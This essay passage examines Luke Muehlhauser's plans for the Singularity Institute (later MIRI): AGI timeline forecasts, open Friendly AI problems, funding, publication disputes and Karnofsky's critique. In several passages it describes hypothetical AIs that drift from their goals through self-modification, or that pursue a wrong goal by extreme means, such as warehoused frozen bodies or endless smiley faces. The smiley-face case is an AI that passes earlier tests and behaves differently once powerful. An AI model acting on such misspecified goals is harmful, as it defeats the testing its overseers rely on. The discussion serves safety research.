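Some people who build AI now expect superhuman AI very soon. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%. His provisional estimate was 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. As the word "minimal" suggests, Legg's threshold is lower than superhuman AI. Dario Amodei, who had argued with Muehlhauser about MIRI's strategy in 2013, used a higher threshold. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes his statement from January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, though a month later he said "possibly".

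Other experts are much more cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert forecast for AGI is 2050. AIMultiple reports that the survey ran in April and May 2026 with 205 experts among the respondents, and that the forecast assumes AGI will happen at some point. The survey also used an unusual test, under which AGI has arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it has.

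Fifteen years earlier, the Oxford conference had also given 2050. If forecasts had kept slipping by a year every year, as Muehlhauser thought they did, the date would now be about 2065. But the two groups answered different questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

Small changes in the question can shift a forecast by decades. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable. Given a 69-year gap within one survey, the difference between Muehlhauser's 2060 and somebody else's 2050 means very little.

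Muehlhauser complained in 2015 that forecasters almost never gave enough detail for readers to find the number they disagreed with. Some forecasts now do. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses three inputs to forecast an "Automated Coder", a milestone in programming alone. One input is how much AI already speeds up coding. The central estimate is that programmers now work at twice their unaided speed, a gain of 100%, and the forecast assumes that this gain grows exponentially. The lowest plausible figure considered is 1.04 times, a gain of 4%. Starting from that figure would delay the result by the time it takes the gain to double between four and five times.

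Nobody can score Muehlhauser's Reddit dates that precisely. If Legg is right and Muehlhauser meant something similar by "AI", it will arrive within his range of 2025 to 2090. He would deserve little credit for that, because the range covers 65 years and he gave it only a 50% chance of being right. If superhuman AI arrives before 2028, his forecast will have done worse than one that gave those years a much higher chance, though it won't have been refuted, since it allowed for early arrival.

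## What did he say the Institute should do, and how did he answer its critics?

Muehlhauser wanted the Institute to help solve the mathematical and philosophical problems of Friendly AI before anyone built superhuman AI. When he took over, the Institute was putting more work into attracting supporters than into those problems, and critics kept asking to see the research.

### Mathematics before code

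In the 2011 interview for MIRI, Anissimov asked why the Institute had produced no AI code. Muehlhauser said most of the open problems were in mathematics and philosophy. When programmers offered to help, the staff asked whether they were brilliant at math. He also ruled out experiments for the time being because he thought they would distract from more urgent work.

A LessWrong reader called XiXiDu asked what the Institute would do with someone as capable as Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, if he offered to work for free. Muehlhauser answered with a list of problems, including how an agent that can rewrite itself can make good decisions.

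Standard decision theories assume that an agent's way of choosing stays fixed, but an AI that can edit its own code could change how it chooses. Before doing so, it has to judge, using only its current reasoning, whether the new version will still pursue the same goals. If the new version is smarter, the current one can't work out everything the new one will do.

Small risks also add up. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of damaging the AI's goals. The chance that they survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he wanted something like a proof at the core of self-modification, so that the AI would not take a new risk with every change.

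Another problem on the list was how to keep an AI's goals stable when its model of the world changes. An AI might start with a model that has people as basic objects and a goal of keeping them alive. If it then adopts a better model that contains only particles, it needs a rule for finding people among the particles. Several rules might give the same answer for everyone alive today but different answers for a frozen body or a digital copy of a brain. With the wrong rule, the AI could fill warehouses with frozen bodies and count that as achieving its goal.

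More evidence would not necessarily correct an AI's mistaken goal. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013, a learning system can notice a false belief when its predictions fail, but an AI with the wrong goal can predict everything correctly.

Muehlhauser admitted that the field was too primitive for anyone to know which subjects would matter. When asked for a concrete result of his own, he offered a summary of recent neuroscience suggesting that brains record how strongly people value their options as well as how they rank them. He said this avoided Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. But strengths of preference solve that problem only if they can be compared between people on a common scale, and measuring each brain separately doesn't provide one.

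Muehlhauser's policy of differential intellectual progress also affected his career advice. When Reddit users asked how to get into AI, he said enough people were already making it more capable and steered the users towards safety work. He told the LessWrong reader Wei Dai that the Institute was not relying on Friendly AI alone and planned more research on how an intelligence explosion might unfold, though most of its work on this was unpublished.

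Muehlhauser said some developments would change the Institute's plans. If AI turned out to be far off and catastrophic bioterrorism only a decade or two away, the Institute would shift its efforts considerably. If another organisation did the same work better, the Institute should close and pass on its staff and donors. If the charity Giving What We Can kept doubling every year and sending skilled people into work on existential risk, the Institute might leave outreach to others and keep only a core research team.

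### What the money would buy

On Reddit, Muehlhauser estimated that fewer than ten people in the world were working on Friendly AI, even after adding up small fractions of many people's time. Fewer than five did serious technical work on it full-time.

In 2011 the Institute spent $368,000 a year on eight staff, an average of $46,000 each. Its summer appeal that year raised $250,000, enough to cover that spending for about eight months, and no donor gave more than $25,000.

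In January 2012 he told LessWrong readers that employing ten top researchers on academic salaries for a decade would cost tens of millions of dollars. Ten people paid $46,000 a year would have cost only $4.6 million over that time, but he wanted mathematicians whom hedge funds, Google and the NSA were also trying to hire, and he wanted to offer them enough security to devote their careers to the problem. Outreach, the Summit and early publications would cost another $500,000 to $3 million a year.

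Muehlhauser said that with $100 million, he would make the case in person to the world's best mathematicians, physicists, AI researchers and formal philosophers, and hire any he convinced. He would bring them together in one building under several research administrators like Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb.

The Institute was not ready for such a team. In the same video, Muehlhauser said it still lacked the researchers and money to explain its open problems in full technical detail. He suggested that people look up a talk by Yudkowsky in the meantime.

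### The missing papers

Muehlhauser had made the critics' case himself in March 2011, before he joined the Institute, when he urged it to publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. He thought this would impress donors, make the Institute more credible, save it from answering the same questions repeatedly and help other researchers contribute.

Muehlhauser changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area in April, and now thought most of the Institute's research should appear as blog posts and working papers, though he still wanted some journal articles. He said more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts and Nick Bostrom's drafts than read the journals. Polishing an accepted paper took dozens of hours, reviewers disliked ideas that sounded weird, and publication took between four months and two years.

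His model was the Polymath Project. In 2009 the mathematician Tim Gowers invited anyone to help solve a difficult problem on his blog, and 27 people wrote 800 comments in 37 days. Gowers then announced he was confident that they had solved both the problem and a harder version of it. Muehlhauser said LessWrong readers had made progress on decision theory in much the same way.

This is a good argument for doing research in public, but much of the Institute's research wasn't public. Muehlhauser estimated that it had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written". The ideas were in people's heads, but nobody had time to write them down.

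A reader called quartz, who had asked about the Institute's lack of rigour, wanted to see a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years. Muehlhauser said he would love one too, as long as it didn't explain how to build dangerous machines. Those 15 years end at the close of 2026, and Friendly AI is still an unsolved problem.

In the top comment under Muehlhauser's video, bryjnar asked where the progress was if the Institute was so focused on solving important problems, and argued that without documents, outsiders could reasonably suspect the work wasn't rigorous. Muehlhauser replied, "I couldn't agree more." He said he talked almost non-stop to his colleagues about publishing and was writing several papers himself. Only one of those he named, a survey of open problems, could count as significant research progress, but he thought the basics had to come first. Bryjnar was glad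 he had a plan.

XiXiDu predicted that the Institute would keep most real progress secret because it was too dangerous to release. Bryjnar saw a dilemma in this, since the Institute needed people to take it seriously but might have to hide the best evidence that they should. Muehlhauser answered that plenty of research could be done openly. Another reader suggested that the Institute demonstrate its rigour on harmless problems, which would at least have let outsiders judge the quality of its work.

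A month later, Muehlhauser told LessWrong readers that his biggest concern was the lack of visible results for donors. Donors could see a yearly conference, a few papers, some web pages and a couple of rationality camps, which he said was "not good enough". He promised four book chapters, an article on the difficulty of AI and several other papers. He also defended the emphasis on outreach, arguing that three researchers could achieve more by creating a platform for twenty than by working alone.

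That works only if the twenty arrive. One LessWrong reader had already noted that years of Yudkowsky's essays had apparently produced no full-time Friendly AI researchers for the Institute. A defender replied that talented people were starting PhDs in AI, but conceded there wasn't much of a core team for them to join.

### Paying for rationality

Some supporters wondered why an AI charity spent so much on teaching people to think clearly. Muehlhauser said people had to overcome their biases and get the answer right in advance, since nobody could try out an intelligence explosion. The teaching also brought in recruits and money. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which taught rationality through its plot, accounted for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the 2011 summer appeal.

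Muehlhauser still thought the two missions should separate. By August 2012 the Institute had helped launch the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to take over the training. He told a Reddit user that a significant fraction of their past donations had probably gone toward Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote about rationality. In future, donors could choose between the two organisations or earmark their money for AI research.

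The split let donors decide what to pay for, but it didn't show that the training worked. The LessWrong reader SilasBarta complained that Muehlhauser kept finding excuses not to publish even anonymous statistics from the rationality camps. Those figures would have been useful evidence, and a programme that taught people to base their beliefs on evidence had particular reason to publish them.

### Karnofsky's critique

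In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He thought withholding money from the Institute would probably do more for its mission than donating.

Karnofsky's first objection was that even a supposedly Friendly AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

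Karnofsky also thought the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. A tool AI would work out which action best served a goal and explain its reasoning, whereas an agent would take the action itself. Karnofsky thought general AI could run as a tool, since practically all software did, and that it could help people design safer agents through experiments. He thought the Institute might be increasing the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

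Finally, he doubted that research done so early would be relevant, because specialised AI might change the world beyond recognition before general AI arrived. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself for having few impressive endorsements, no clear measures of success and an unproven belief in its own superior rationality. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser later told Reddit users that the Institute had won in court and was getting the money back.

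After reading a draft of Karnofsky's criticisms, Muehlhauser replied that they were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this frankness in the Institute's favour, but outsiders still had to trust that good answers existed.

In his full reply, Muehlhauser relied on Yudkowsky's argument that tools have hidden dangers too, so they also need experts in Friendly AI. He added that people have a reason to build agents because agents are more powerful, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated this kind of race and thought anyone reckless enough to launch an unsafe agent would ignore Friendliness theory anyway, so security measures would help more.

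Muehlhauser was right about the incentive to build agents. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, although they could have stopped at systems that only answer questions. But they also test and correct their agents as they go, which is closer to the experimental approach Karnofsky wanted than to completing a theory in advance.

On relevance, Muehlhauser said the case for the Institute did not depend on a sudden jump in AI. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they might not do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds that they would. The Institute's experts would also study which work was likely to remain useful. Karnofsky accepted that his objections had less force against this broader mission, but said it made the Institute's results harder to judge, so donors would need more confidence in the organisation itself. Karnofsky had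 enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays, the fan fiction and the Summit, but did not think they were impressive enough to justify that confidence.

During the argument about competence, Muehlhauser also defended his rapid promotion better than he had in his video, where he said that people at the Institute didn't need to "pay their dues". In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he admitted that he had no management experience before the job, but said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts said, asking people who had solved it before and following their advice. When he phoned the Institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

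Yudkowsky claimed that the recent improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed and listed changes that had cost very little. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the money had kept it going long enough to find Muehlhauser.

These changes are good evidence that promoting him was sensible, but they also led one commenter to ask whether an institute that had overlooked basic books on running a charity might be overlooking the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

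### The turn to technical research

In the October 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei that he had switched his focus from strategic to technical research at the start of that year. According to MIRI's transcript, he switched because nobody else would do the technical work, it attracted smarter people, and academics took more interest in it. He also expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to design a Friendly AI. CFAR, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had taken over much of the other work.

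MIRI now had some research to show. A workshop in November 2012 had led to a new approach to probability in mathematical logic, and Paul Christiano was turning it into a journal article. But Yudkowsky still needed to write up a list of open problems, perhaps starting with a draft on Facebook. Muehlhauser had told LessWrong readers almost two years earlier that the Institute wanted to write such a list.

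Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also questioned whether developers had to design for safety from the start, since more technical research might let them add it later. Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous because it used a neural network for vision that its makers didn't fully understand. Yudkowsky said he would be happy to use a well-understood learning algorithm for vision. He was much more worried about opaque methods controlling how an AI changed itself.

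They also disagreed about how much testing could show. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had made people happy 10,000 times by getting them to smile. Once it became powerful enough, it might produce endless smiley faces instead. The earlier tests would not have revealed this, because the AI had lacked that option. Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI with such a crude goal would probably fail long before it became so powerful.

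Muehlhauser compared making AI safe to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add backup hardware. Steinhardt replied that space is a simple environment, and Muehlhauser agreed that superhuman AI would need far more work. His answer suggests he did not expect mathematics alone to make AI safe, though he now put it first.

Steinhardt predicted that developers would look for ways to give AI complicated goals without writing them out by hand. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem, and Steinhardt didn't know of anyone. Yudkowsky expected that nobody would be working on it in 30 years either. Anthropic's work on Claude's character shows that companies took up the problem much sooner than he expected, though nobody knows whether their methods will work on superhuman AI.

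### What to tell the public

Muehlhauser wanted more people to know about the danger. On Reddit he said the Institute was raising awareness and might make an explanatory video or infographic. But he also feared that convincing the US military of the danger would start a race with China.

XiXiDu had asked him a similar question in January 2012, about what the Institute would do if it thought general AI was at most ten years away. Muehlhauser said that if this was obvious to everyone, Friendly AI would attract more support, but hundreds of well-funded rivals might also appear. The Institute would step up its own research and might then develop safety methods for AI that others had designed without Friendliness in mind. These methods would work less well, but the Institute could share them widely.

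If the Institute alone had the evidence, it might keep the finding from the public and take it to individual supporters. They could then fund a Friendly AI project, hopefully without prompting dozens of other teams to speed up.

Muehlhauser could, without contradicting himself, publicise the danger of AI while keeping quiet about a finding that dangerous AI was close. But outsiders could then no longer assume that the Institute's public forecasts were its real ones. Nothing in these sessions suggests that he was hiding an early date, but his answer gave people a reason to wonder. Private donors would also have had to judge an alarming claim without criticism from outside experts.

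### What became of the plan

MIRI continued its mathematical research after Muehlhauser left in 2015. In 2016, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. In 2011, Muehlhauser had listed this kind of uncertainty among the fundamental problems, and MIRI's leadership considered the result serious progress on at least two of its main problems.

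In 2024 MIRI shifted its focus to policy and public outreach. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) welcomed the change, agreeing that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time and that work on more capable AI therefore had to slow down. A campaign for a slowdown has to persuade governments that powerful AI may be close, and Muehlhauser had feared that persuading them of this would start a race. The reader also wondered whether staff whom MIRI may have hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could adapt to policy work.
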